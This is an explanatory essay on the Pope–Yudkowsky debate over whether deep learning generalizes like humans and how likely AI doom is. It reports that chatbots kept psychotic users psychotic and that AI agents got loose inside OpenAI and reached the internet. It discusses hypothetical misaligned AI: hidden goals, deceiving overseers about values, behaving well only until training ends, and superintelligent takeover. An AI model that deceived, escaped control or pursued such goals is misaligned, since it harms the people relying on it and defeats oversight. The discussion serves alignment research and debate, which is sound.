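# Quintin Pope's case that deep learning generalizes like humans, and the dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky

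## What Yudkowsky argued on Bankless

In February 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky told the hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, that artificial intelligence is on course to kill everyone on Earth. The episode was titled "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky". On 21 March the AI researcher Quintin Pope answered the interview passage by passage on LessWrong, a web forum Yudkowsky had founded. Both men work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to have the goals and behaviour its makers intend, and they disagree about how hard it is. Yudkowsky could see no good outcome unless he had made a mistake somewhere. Pope, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), put the chance of doom at around 5%.

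Yudkowsky is a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. By 2023 he had spent about twenty years on the problem and was taking a sabbatical. He has not softened his view since, and in September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists events since the book's publication, including AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet.

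Pope was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University when he wrote the reply. According to *The conscience of AI*, a February 2024 profile from the university, he came to the field from physics, worried that the default path would end badly, but research on language models made him less worried. By the time of the profile, he put the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1%. He had also won a $50,000 first prize from the funder Open Philanthropy for an essay against one of the standard arguments from human evolution.

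Pope's outlook comes from shard theory, which he developed with Alex Turner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, illustrates the theory with friendship. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward centre activates, and the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or telling the joke, grow stronger. With enough repetition, this leaves a "shard", an influence on decisions that activates in the right context. On this account, a person's values are a collection of shards rather than one master goal. Pope told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values through a process as close as possible to the one that forms them in people. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly, but a copy made with a brush is closer to the original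 if the texture of the brushwork turns out to matter.

### How a network learns

A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. A model with a single weight, *w*, might predict a taxi fare by multiplying the distance by *w*. Suppose its only training example is a 2 km ride that cost 6 dollars. If *w* starts at 1, the model predicts 2 dollars, which is off by 4, so the squared error is 16. Gradient descent adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the error. The slope of the squared error here is 2 × (2*w* − 6) × 2, or −16 when *w* is 1, so raising *w* lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 2.6 and the prediction to 5.20 dollars. Another step takes the weight to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3, the rate in dollars per kilometre, which no programmer entered.

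For a 100 km ride, the model will predict a fare of about 300 dollars. If the taxi company has a flat rate for long trips, that prediction is wrong, even though the model's training error was almost zero. Generalization is how a trained system behaves on inputs unlike those it learned from, and the disagreement between Pope and Yudkowsky is largely about how deep learning systems generalize.

Language models learn in the same way, but they have billions of weights instead of one, and the error measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs and further training adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of output more likely. When Pope writes of current alignment techniques, he mostly means RLHF and similar practical methods, such as red teaming, in which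 testers try to provoke bad behaviour. All of these methods raise the same worry as the taxi problem. Even if a model behaves well wherever people can check on it, its makers still have to ask what it will do where they can't.

### From mind space to extinction

Yudkowsky put the danger from ChatGPT at zero because it wasn't smart enough. He was talking about superintelligence, which he defined as a system that can beat any human, and human civilization as a whole, at every cognitive task. He compared it to the chess program Stockfish. A human opponent can't predict Stockfish's next move but can predict that Stockfish will win. Similarly, Yudkowsky said he didn't know what a superintelligence would do, only that it would end up arranging the world as its goals require. If those goals don't include people, then people are, in his phrase, "made of atoms that it can use for something else".

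Ryan Sean Adams, one of the hosts, asked whether such a system might simply ignore humans, or leave Earth alone and go elsewhere. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would spare us if it cared even a little, but he thought a little caring was as hard to produce as a lot. He compared it to a computer that runs Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time, which still needs somebody to have written all of Windows 11. Whether an AI would spare us therefore depends on where its goals come from.

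Yudkowsky began by picturing the space of possible minds as a giant sphere, with all of humanity in one tiny corner. He said the sphere contains minds as kind as people, and kinder ones, but that nobody knows how to pick one out. The size of the space settles little by itself, because the difficulty depends on whether training lands close to the human corner. Pope attacks the picture on that point.

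Adams then asked why it should be so difficult to align an AI with even basic morality. Yudkowsky answered that people lack the technology to align an AI even well enough to make a copy of a strawberry, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. He chose a task that nobody can do today, so the AI would have to invent new biotechnology or nanotechnology, and its makers couldn't keep it safe by limiting its intelligence. The task also involves no fine points of ethics, so nobody could blame a failure on the vagueness of human values. Pope rejects the strawberry task as a test of alignment.

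Yudkowsky's evidence came from human evolution. Over millions of generations, natural selection optimized our ancestors for one thing, inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads its genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. Yet humans had no concept of a gene until scientists discovered genes. In the environment where humans evolved, their drives tended to produce children. In a modern environment, the same drives lead people to have sex with condoms, and men do not compete to donate to sperm banks. His other example was ice cream. He concluded that no law of physics, computation or logic guarantees that optimizing hard for a simple criterion will produce an intelligence that wants to satisfy that criterion.

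This is hard to fault as a statement about guarantees, since humans are the counterexample. The case for near-certain doom also requires a mismatch to be the default outcome, and Yudkowsky asserted that too, calling it "the obvious thing to expect to happen with AI". The step from "can fail" to "will fail" depends on how closely training a network resembles the evolution of a species. Evolution is also the only process he could point to that has already produced a general intelligence. His argument therefore relies heavily on one case, which is why Pope spends so much of his reply on it.

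Yudkowsky thought gradient descent would produce even weirder results than natural selection. Natural selection has what he called a much narrower information bottleneck, because it can shape a creature only through the genome, which holds comparatively little information. He thought this favoured simple solutions. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every weight in a network directly. He imagined an engineer finding that the resulting system wants thousands or millions of little things, none of them quite what the engineer intended. When pressed for an example, he gave a "very unreliable wild guess" that an AI trained hard to predict humans might come to like tiny pseudo-humans that are easier to predict than real ones.

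In the follow-up session, a listener asked why AI wouldn't absorb human values along with everything else, since it learns from data that people wrote. This was closer to Pope's own view than anything the hosts had asked. Yudkowsky conceded "a distant glimmer of hope", because a model that predicts people well must understand something about how they decide, and researchers could perhaps find human values within that understanding. But he didn't expect any single, clearly labelled part of the model to correspond to morality, and he knew of no obvious way to make such a part control the AI's planning if someone did find it. He also saw nothing in the data that would make an AI act on human values just because it knew what they were.

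Yudkowsky argued that none of this would lead to extinction if people could try again. He compared alignment to the early history of AI itself. In 1955 its founders proposed to make substantial progress on problems such as understanding language with ten researchers in a summer, and it took about seventy years. He had met two of the founders and didn't think they were stupid. In his view sciences normally develop this way, with optimists trying things and failing, and the survivors learning why the problem is hard. He said we could work out how to align AI too if we had fifty years and unlimited retries. But he argued that the first serious failure with a superintelligence would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

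Yudkowsky also expected no useful warning, and predicted that superintelligence will kill everyone before lesser AIs have killed a million people. He compared AI to a nuclear weapon made of laundry detergent that spits out gold as it grows, until it passes a size that nobody can calculate and ignites the atmosphere. He argued that people couldn't ask a superintelligence to solve alignment for them, because an AI willing to answer honestly would already have to be aligned.

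This last part of the argument explains more of the gap between Yudkowsky's estimate and other people's than the rest does. Someone could accept everything he said about evolution and still expect engineers to catch bad goals in weak systems, fix them, and apply the lessons to stronger ones. His extreme pessimism requires that those lessons fail to carry over, or that there is no time to learn them. He still allowed for some hope, telling the hosts he would keep working because he might be wrong in some way that makes the problem much easier than it looks.

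### Two meanings of "scale"

The phrase "current methods won't scale" can mean that bigger and better language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. It can also mean that they will become AGI, but that alignment methods such as RLHF will stop working on them. The first would reduce the danger from language models, while the second would lead to roughly the disaster Yudkowsky described.

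On the first question, Pope's post says Yudkowsky "apparently" thinks that current approaches will not reach AGI. Yudkowsky was less definite in the interview. He hoped that the technology would saturate with this generation or the next, and that a ten-year AI winter would follow. He based this hope on the unreliability of language models, which suited jobs where being right 80% of the time is enough but not jobs that need 99.999%. Then he added, "This is not what I actually predict." He expected some small part of the money pouring into the field to accomplish something, but didn't specify whether that would be a larger language model or a new invention. Later he doubted that successors of GPT-3 would be what kills everyone, though he left open that one of them might, "in like GPT-7". OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, called the latest frontier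 model in early December 2026.

Pope was more confident in the current technology. Researchers had already tried many alternatives, including networks that edit their own weights, learned optimizers that optimize themselves, and simulated evolution of network designs. Most worked less well than the standard method of training on text followed by a little reinforcement learning. Pope took this as a reason to expect that the standard method would last and that progress would be fast but smooth.

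In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that Yann LeCun, who left Meta to build a different kind of system at a startup, still considers large language models a dead end.

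Faster progress on the first question does not show that Pope is right about the second. Yudkowsky dismissed the work of stopping language models from threatening their users as a problem that "just kind of looks related" to alignment. On the podcast, he credited Paul Christiano with inventing RLHF and named him as the main technical critic of his own view. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 Christiano was warning of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and calling for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape.

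### The shape of Pope's reply

In the post, Pope makes several claims about how brains and networks learn, what data they learn from, and what evolution did and did not shape. "Deep learning generalizes like humans" is a convenient label for his position rather than a single thesis in the post, and a reader can accept some of the claims while rejecting others. The claims fall into three steps.

Pope argues that few learning processes can build powerful minds, and that the ones that can resemble the brain's and will learn mostly from human writing. He therefore expects trained models to end up much closer to people than Yudkowsky's image of a giant sphere of possible minds suggests.

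Pope argues that evolution shaped how humans learn, but that people's values form during their own lifetimes. Because gradient descent acts directly on a network's values, he considers human history a poor guide to what it will do.

Pope argues that new ways of making models more capable have so far mostly been compatible with existing alignment methods, and that future problems will largely be ordinary engineering.

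## Why Pope expects trained models to resemble human minds

In response to Yudkowsky's giant sphere of possible minds, Pope argues that AI developers can only build the minds that workable training methods and available data produce. He expects those minds to be few and fairly human.

### Thin surfaces in a large space

The intrinsic dimension of a set is how many numbers it takes to locate a point within that set. For example, a car's navigation device shows its position in three-dimensional space as latitude, longitude and altitude. If the car never leaves one mountain road, its distance from the start of the road determines all three, so the road has an intrinsic dimension of one.

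A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers. Nearly every such list looks like static, but the few that look like a face or a street lie on much thinner surfaces, called manifolds. Pope thinks the same holds for powerful minds, both those that arise in universes like ours and those people could build soon. He compares such a manifold to a sparse hairball of thin, twisted strands with vast gaps between them.

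Suppose that minds can differ in 100 ways, and that the ones we could build vary freely in three of them but cover only 1% of the range in each of the other 97. They would then fill 0.01<sup>97</sup> of the space of possible minds, which is a decimal point followed by 193 zeros and a 1, so we could infer almost nothing about what developers will produce from the size of that space.

Minds can differ greatly even in a space with few dimensions. One commenter under Pope's post accepted his geometry but thought it left Yudkowsky's picture mostly intact. If mind space has 40 intrinsic dimensions and all humans share the same position on 37 of them, humans differ in only three and occupy a small part of the space. Pope answered that a network's design and training algorithm contribute little information compared with its data, so human data can bring a model surprisingly close to people despite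 large differences in how the two learn. Because nobody has a sample of minds from which to measure the dimension of mind space, the geometry can only rebut a bad argument for doom, and Pope's positive case depends on the learning process and the data.

### Similar learning, similar data

According to *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, the brain and the best AI systems both learn mostly through self-supervised prediction, in which the data supply the right answers. A language model predicts the next words of a text, and a brain predicts what it will see or hear. In both cases, a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning directs the resulting abilities towards something useful. Pope adds that researchers had recently made AI training even more like the brain's learning by using reward signals throughout training instead of only at the end.

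He finds the resemblance significant because most of these researchers were looking for whatever worked best on language, not trying to copy the brain, yet they arrived at something similar to what evolution produced. Pope infers that few learning processes can build a powerful mind. He also points to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Its inventors made it for language, but with almost no changes it can learn to recognize images, process audio and play games. He thinks vision models and language models differ mainly in the data they learn from.

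Two cases of convergence are some evidence of a resemblance, but "predict a lot, then learn from reward" is a coarse description that doesn't specify what is rewarded. A child's brain rewards food, company and relief from pain, while a language model's reward comes from raters or from tests of its work. Two systems could match Pope's description and still end up with quite different goals. The resemblance also depends on reinforcement learning remaining a small part of training.

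Pope thinks the training data further narrow the range of likely AI minds, because he expects powerful AIs to learn mainly from human text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. He thinks the content of the data will shape a model more than the details of the algorithm, because learning processes are much simpler than data. He even expects humans to cover more of the range of future minds than people suppose, rather than occupying one corner of it, since human lives differ a good deal and most AIs will draw on human sources.

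### What the two experiments measured

Pope also claims, citing two papers, that once developers choose a learning process and a dataset, the resulting mind can vary little.

*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem of combining parts of separately trained networks. A network's encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, and its decoder turns that list into an answer. If researchers train the same design twice from different random starting weights, the two encoders produce different numbers for the same picture, and a decoder from one run fails with the encoder from the other. However, the angles between the lists for different pictures stay roughly the same across runs, as if one encoder's lists were a rotated copy of the other's.

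The researchers therefore described each input by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, which they called anchors. If *e*(*x*) is the encoder's list for input *x*, and the anchors are *a*₁ to *a*ₖ, the new description is

*r*(*x*) = (cos(*e*(*x*), *e*(*a*₁)), …, cos(*e*(*x*), *e*(*a*ₖ))).

Suppose one run puts a picture at (3, 4) and an anchor at (1, 0). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. If a second run rotates everything by a quarter turn, the picture is at (−4, 3) and the anchor at (0, 1), and the cosine is still 0.6. A decoder trained on cosines can work with either encoder.

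The team then swapped parts between networks without further training, which they called zero-shot stitching. For text, they used two versions of BERT, plus ELECTRA and RoBERTa, all pre-trained language encoders. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect.

| Task | Original pair, with anchors | Swapped, with anchors | Swapped, without anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 88.1 | 75.9 | 21.5 |
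| Topic of an encyclopedia entry | 97.4 | 80.5 | 7.0 |
| Amazon review, good or bad | 85.1 | 72.4 | 49.6 |
| Amazon review, exact rating | 48.9 | 33.2 | 19.0 |

Swapping worked across languages too. A classifier trained only on English reviews scored 90.1 in English, 82.8 on Spanish reviews with a Spanish encoder, and 65.7 on Japanese ones. Swapping worked less well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where one classifier scored 78.9 with its own encoder and between 30.8 and 48.3 with three others. Moschella and colleagues also trained about 2,000 models to classify documents in a network, and found that the more accurate models tended to be more similar to a good reference model.

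This supports a modest version of Pope's claim. Networks that do well on similar tasks seem to organize their inputs in similar ways, although much is lost when their parts are swapped. His summary, that we can stitch models together "without any retraining", omits that the decoder must first be trained on the angles. When the researchers swapped parts between ordinary image-reconstruction networks, whose decoders had not been trained this way, the average error rose from 1.6 to about 100.

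Pope's description of the other paper needs more correction. In *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained large networks while letting the weights change in only a small number of directions. Pope describes the result as an ImageNet classifier trained with 40 parameters out of nearly 30 million, which combines details from two experiments. The network with 28.5 million weights was trained in 40 directions on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. The ImageNet experiment used a different network and 120 directions.

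More importantly, the 40 directions came from an earlier training run. The researchers first trained the network normally for 50 or 100 passes through the data and saved its weights after each pass. They then calculated the 40 directions along which the weights had moved most. Finally they returned the network to the same starting weights and trained it again, allowing only

*w* = *w*₀ + *z*₁*u*₁ + … + *z*₄₀*u*₄₀,

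where *w*₀ is the list of starting weights, the *u*'s are the 40 directions, and the *z*'s are the only numbers that training can change. With directions from 50 passes, the network classified 68.7% of test pictures correctly, against 68.9% for ordinary training over 200 passes. It wasn't simply repeating the earlier run, which had reached only 58.4% by that point.

Each direction is a list of 28.5 million numbers, so the earlier run supplied 1.14 billion numbers before the 40 free ones were set. Random directions do much worse. On a small network with 78,330 weights, earlier methods using 7,982 random directions reached 58% and 70% accuracy, while Li and colleagues reached 85% with 15 directions from a previous run.

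So 40 numbers can be enough once somebody has found the road, just as one number is enough to locate a car on it. Pope's inference about possible minds requires that the networks from all the different starting points lie on one small surface, which the experiment didn't test. The experiment isn't evidence against him either, because two networks with very different weights can behave alike. The stitching results are much better evidence for his view because they compare separate training runs, though they concern how networks represent reviews and photographs, not any system's goals.

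### Goals with many examples, and goals with none

Nobody could raise a child whose values revolve around duplicating one strawberry, so Pope thinks that Yudkowsky's strawberry task asks for a way of forming values quite unlike the only one known to produce human values. He argues that in deep learning, how easily developers can instil a tendency depends roughly on how much training data demonstrates it. There are a great many examples of people acting on human values, following instructions, doing research and supervising AI systems, but practically none of people duplicating strawberries at the cellular level.

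If somebody needed the strawberry, Pope would train a model on those broader goals and direct it through many steps of largely automated research under human supervision. The model would have many goals besides making strawberries. Pope doesn't want a method that works equally well for every goal, because such a method would also make it easy to build an AI devoted to making paperclips.

This is a good reason not to treat the strawberry task as a test of whether developers can give an AI decent values. It is less convincing about the danger Yudkowsky had in mind. The task requires superhuman abilities, and Pope's research model would need them too. The model's safety would depend on whether human supervisors can still judge the steps. Human text has no examples of anyone behaving well with superhuman abilities. It also contains many examples of people lying and cheating, so the quantity of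 data doesn't determine which human tendencies a model picks up.

Pope also rejects Yudkowsky's guess about tiny pseudo-humans. He thinks that training on an objective almost never produces a system that wants to maximize that objective. Similarly, water runs downhill but doesn't dig a lakebed deeper to get lower. GPT models predict text, but he sees no sign that they want to. When a prompt tells them that they can influence their future training data, they pick texts that suit the role the prompt gives them rather than the most predictable ones.

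Pope's other example was human vision. The brain works hard to predict what the eyes will see, but he said nobody sits in a dark room to make the view easier to predict. After readers objected, he added that this "overclaims a bit in regards to humans". Some of the brain's reward signals depend on its own activity and might track how predictable the surroundings are. People also keep learning from reward throughout their lives, and the brain sometimes attributes an outcome to the wrong cause. Someone who often found their surroundings unpredictable just before something unpleasant happened might come to dislike unpredictability itself. Pope still thinks people rarely care much about how accurate their visual predictions are in the long run.

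Pope and Yudkowsky both think that a system usually ends up with goals other than the one its training optimized. Yudkowsky expects those goals to be strange, while Pope expects them to reflect the training data and the behaviour that earned reward.

### Knowing and caring

Once GPT-4 was answering everyday moral questions sensibly, people began to ask whether researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, should become more hopeful. The researchers usually replied that a model may know what people value and not care. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this reply skipped a problem MIRI had once considered hard. To use an AI's understanding of human values, people need it in an explicit form that they can consult to find out how good or bad an outcome is. An AI could understand human values without giving people this, because it could lie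 about them or stay silent.

Matthew Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected AIs to understand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about them. But he quoted a 2016 paper in which Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He argued that GPT-4 could already do this in text nearly as well as an average person, and that this part of alignment had therefore turned out easier than MIRI expected.

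Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because engineers have to get those values into an AI's preferences, and complex values are easy to get wrong. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine.

Whether an explicit guide to human values is useful matters more than who believed what in 2008. Such a guide does shorten a programmer's job, because the programmer can write "ask the language model what is good" instead of spelling out everything people care about. One commenter objected that "phone a random person and ask" is just as short. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be built into the planning system and check each step. That is an advantage, but a powerful planner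 would also search for plans that the model rates highly by mistake. The harder it searches, the more accurate the ratings have to be, and an average person's accuracy may not be enough.

Barnett later put more weight on behaviour. In older thought experiments, an AI causes a disaster by following an instruction literally, whereas language models usually do what the user meant. This is evidence about what models do as well as what they know, and it is fair to ask people who say that a model merely predicts human preferences how they can tell. But Pope's own distinction is a problem for this argument, because if predicting text doesn't show that a model wants to predict text, then helping people doesn't show that it wants to help them.

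In *If AIs are trained on human data*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human training data makes AIs more likely to care about human concepts, but say that "this doesn't help much". They compare this to monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to type the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare but still won't manage that one act. They expect an advanced AI to pursue whatever results from its many internal forces, and point to chatbots that seem to work at keeping psychotic people psychotic. Some of the AI's drives might be loosely connected to human concepts, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider caring in exactly the right way a narrow target.

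The monkeys illustrate this view but don't support it, because training, unlike their typing, isn't random. The dispute is over how far human data shifts the odds. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain more broadly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers theoretical arguments and long parables where readers would expect evidence. The chatbots are evidence that training on human text doesn't reliably produce humane behaviour.

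### Counting the ways to go wrong

The idea of a narrow target often comes with a counting argument: there are many more bad goals than good ones, and a model with a bad goal could still behave well in training, so a trained model will probably have a bad goal. In a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Pope objected that the same reasoning would prove that deep learning can't work.

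If a network learns the right answers to ten of 20 yes-or-no questions, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways it could answer the other ten, and only one is entirely correct. If all of them were equally likely, the network would do no better than guessing on new questions. Real networks do far better because they have an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

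That defeats an argument that simply counts possible goals. The best reply to Belrose and Pope is to weight each goal by how strongly training favours it, then ask whether training is more likely to produce a good one. A model with a rich picture of the world already represents human values, so it may need very little extra machinery to aim at them. But the same picture makes it easier to aim at almost anything else. The result depends on how simple the intended goal is compared with its rivals, including long-term goals that would lead a model to behave well only until training ends. Neither side has measured this, so although Belrose and Pope have refuted one argument for doom, they have not shown that training favours good goals.

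### Similar errors, similar values

If trained models resemble human minds, tasks that are easy for people should mostly be easy for the models too. Pope's post includes an example that fits this poorly. In 2023, GPT-4 could beat most people on a range of difficult exams but couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence. Pope used the example to argue that an AI could be dangerous while still being worse than people at some tasks.

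The example also shows that different things were hard for GPT-4 than for people, even though it had learned largely from human writing. This one difference doesn't refute Pope, because he expects models to be closer to people than the sphere suggests, but not identical to them.

None of this measures values, and similar representations don't guarantee similar values. If a network sorts reviews into good and bad, swapping the two labels at its output makes it recommend the worst products, even though its internal representations of the reviews haven't changed. People can also share concepts without sharing values. A con artist, for example, may understand trust as well as the victim does. Shared concepts make it easier to give an AI a human goal, but something still has to connect those concepts to its behavior, and in Pope's account reinforcement learning does this.

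An AI might also be safe without being much like us. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safe motivations should above all lead an AI to reject opportunities to go rogue, whatever long-term outcomes it prefers. The concepts and drives behind those refusals needn't be especially human, as long as the AI behaves safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. If so, alignment could be manageable, as Pope believes, even if models resemble people less closely than he expects. A close resemblance might not be enough to make an AI safe, since people with great power have often behaved badly.

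## Whether human evolution predicts how AIs turn out

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting training to produce the wrong goals is that natural selection did so with humans. He had made this argument more carefully in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster, than he did on Bankless. In item 16, he argues that even training an AI very hard on an exact loss function, the measure of error that training lowers, does not by itself produce an AI that represents that function internally and keeps pursuing it in new environments. His evidence is again human evolution, "the only case we know about". He also suspects a deeper cause: a search with limited resources finds systems that behave as required before it finds systems that want what the training rewards.

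Pope partly agrees, since he also doubts that training makes an AI adopt the training objective as its own goal. But item 16 leaves open how far the AI's goals will be from that objective. Yudkowsky also sets a low bar for success in the same list, where he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Item 16 therefore supports near-certain extinction only if human evolution shows that goals tend to end up very far from the training objective, and Pope thinks it shows roughly nothing about AI.

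### Three levels of a learning process

After readers questioned his treatment of evolution, Pope added a long explanation to *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. In it, he divides every existing learning process in people, animals or machines into three levels.

| Level | What it does | In humans | In AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
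| Middle | Stores what the learner has learned | Connectome (the connections between neurons) | Weights |
| Bottom | Applies it to the current situation | Activations | Activations |

The top level determines how the parts connect, what counts as error or reward, and how experience changes the connections. Experience then fills the middle level. Activations are the short-lived signals that combine this stored knowledge with the current situation. The genome directly wires a few circuits, such as those that regulate the heartbeat, and it influences people's values through the brain's reward system. But Pope thinks people learn the values themselves during their lives.

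Natural selection acts on the top level, so a hunter's children don't inherit her tracking skills through her genes and have to learn them themselves. Gradient descent acts on the middle level, which holds whatever knowledge and goals an AI has. Gradient descent can also specify far more. Yudkowsky once estimated that evolution has stored 7.5 megabytes of data in a human, whereas a model with ten billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 20,000 megabytes. Pope compares evolution to someone trying to direct a plane to a particular airport by shaping its fuselage at takeoff, without knowing where the airport is.

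Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in item 15 of *AGI Ruin*, where he predicted that readers would use the narrower bottleneck to explain away the human case. He advised scepticism towards anyone who ignores the one example of an optimization process producing a general intelligence. Human evolution is worth studying because it is the only example, but it may not be typical.

### Two readings of ice cream

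On Bankless, Yudkowsky said that people evolved to want things like honey and cooked gazelle, and that ice cream then suited their taste buds better than anything in the ancestral environment. This sounds like a system trained in one environment and deployed in another. If humans "trained" on gazelle and then chose ice cream when deployed in the modern world, their behaviour in training did not predict their behaviour in deployment at all.

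Pope objects that no human went through both stages. Some people grew up eating gazelles and others ice cream. Both groups had reward circuits that respond to sugar, fat and salt, but different foods activated them, so each group came to like the foods that had rewarded it.

The taxi model from earlier shows the difference. Suppose a company trains it in a town where rides cost 3 dollars per kilometre, then uses it in a town where they cost 5. The model gets the fares wrong, which is a failure of generalization. If the company instead trains a fresh copy on fares from the second town, that copy learns to multiply by 5. The two copies give different fares, but neither has generalized badly. Pope thinks ancestral and modern humans are like the two copies, so the only lesson for AI is that rewarding a learner for something makes it do similar things in future. He therefore advises against rewarding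 AIs for bad actions.

On the second reading, individual brains learned as usual and did not generalize badly, but the human reward system did. A taste for sugar and fat led ancestral humans to nourishing food and leads modern ones to ice cream. AI developers also have to build reward systems, and Pope concedes that many of these are themselves learned and that their creators don't know exactly what they reward.

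The writer Zvi Mowshowitz took little comfort from the same reading, because on that reading values depend on the details of each training run, and developers keep changing those details to build more capable systems. Pope found this baffling, as he couldn't see where else a system's values would come from. Both points can be right, since training may determine an AI's values quite reliably while developers remain poor at choosing training that produces the values they want.

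Pope also argues that ancestral humans couldn't have valued genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. Evolution therefore could never select reward circuits for making people value that concept. It would have been an enormous coincidence if circuits selected for other effects had made people value genetic fitness once scientists discovered genes. An AI, by contrast, will presumably have a concept of human values while gradient descent is still shaping its goals.

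This explains why most people who learn about genetic fitness today don't start pursuing it. Developers have an opportunity that evolution lacked, but they still have to reward the concept they intend rather than a close substitute, such as pleasing the people who rate the answers.

Some writers deny that evolution failed. Jacob Cannell pointed out that there are about 8 billion humans and only 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, in a comment on *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, alignment researcher Jan Kulveit's reply to Pope. Another commenter answered that birth rates in industrialized countries have fallen below replacement. Item 16 is about what people pursue, so a large population doesn't refute it. But Cannell's figures weaken the argument that imperfect goals lead to disaster, because humans have so far spread their genes very successfully without trying to.

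### What an upbringing can show

Pope thinks that human upbringing is much better evidence about AI than human evolution. His case against using evolution relies on the principle that two different learning systems, trained on different data, usually diverge more than a single system does when given two kinds of data. A natural question, which he doesn't address in his post, is whether this principle also weakens inferences from children to AIs.

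It does seem to weaken them. Ancestral and modern humans at least have nearly the same genome, but a child and a language model differ in how they learn, what data they learn from and what they are rewarded for. If the principle makes it risky to reason from one group of humans to another, it should be riskier still to reason from humans to language models.

Pope's best defence came later, in a reply to Mowshowitz. He argued that the overall similarity between two processes matters less than whether their shared parts play the same role in both. For example, brains learn from far less data than GPT-4 needed, so some designs must be able to learn much more efficiently. That inference holds even though brains and GPT-4 differ in many other ways.

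Inferring an AI's values from how humans learn requires more similarities between the two. Children who grow up among kind people may become kind partly because their genes make company and approval rewarding. A model trained on text about kind people may have nothing equivalent. Human learning can therefore support Pope's general claim that rewards shape values, but not a prediction that a particular kind of training will produce decent values. In a footnote to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, posted in April 2023, Pope claims little for the comparison with human learning, writing that being more informative than evolution is "such a stupidly low bar".

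### Learning after release

In his first comment on Pope's March post, Yudkowsky called it "kinda long" and asked for the strongest part, to judge from it whether the rest would hold up. Pope chose his section on self-improvement, where he was "pretty sure" that Yudkowsky was simply wrong, but added that he would be most interested in an answer on evolution.

Yudkowsky replied only to Pope's point about self-improvement. On the podcast he had said that current AI doesn't get smarter as you run it, and Pope had answered that models do get smarter as developers train them. Yudkowsky said Pope had completely misunderstood him, and that he had meant GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone uses it. Pope admitted that this reading had never occurred to him, because he saw a person's lifelong learning and a single use of a finished model as completely different.

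Pope added the correction to his post but still disagreed. Continual learning means that a system keeps learning while it is in use. Pope called AI's weakness at it a deficit "of degree, and not of kind". AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, updated its weights only between games, but its makers could have had it update after every move. OpenAI could likewise have trained GPT-4 during conversations, though that would have been expensive and complicated, and users could have fed it harmful data. Pope expected steady progress on continual learning, with no sudden leap when somebody solved it.

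Yudkowsky also objected that Pope had chosen to respond to an unscripted podcast for a lay audience, and suggested he pick an item from *AGI Ruin* instead. Pope replied that he had done so seven months earlier, in a post about item 16, which had attracted less than 5% as many comments as the new post got in a day.

In 2026 most AI systems still don't learn this way. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) gives the example of explaining something to a language model and finding that it remembers none of it in the next conversation. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complained in a talk on continual-learning benchmarks that the field measures how smart AI agents are but not how much they learn. There has been progress, such as Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana published in February 2026. In this method, a second network reads a document and immediately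 produces a small change to a language model's weights, without a long training run.

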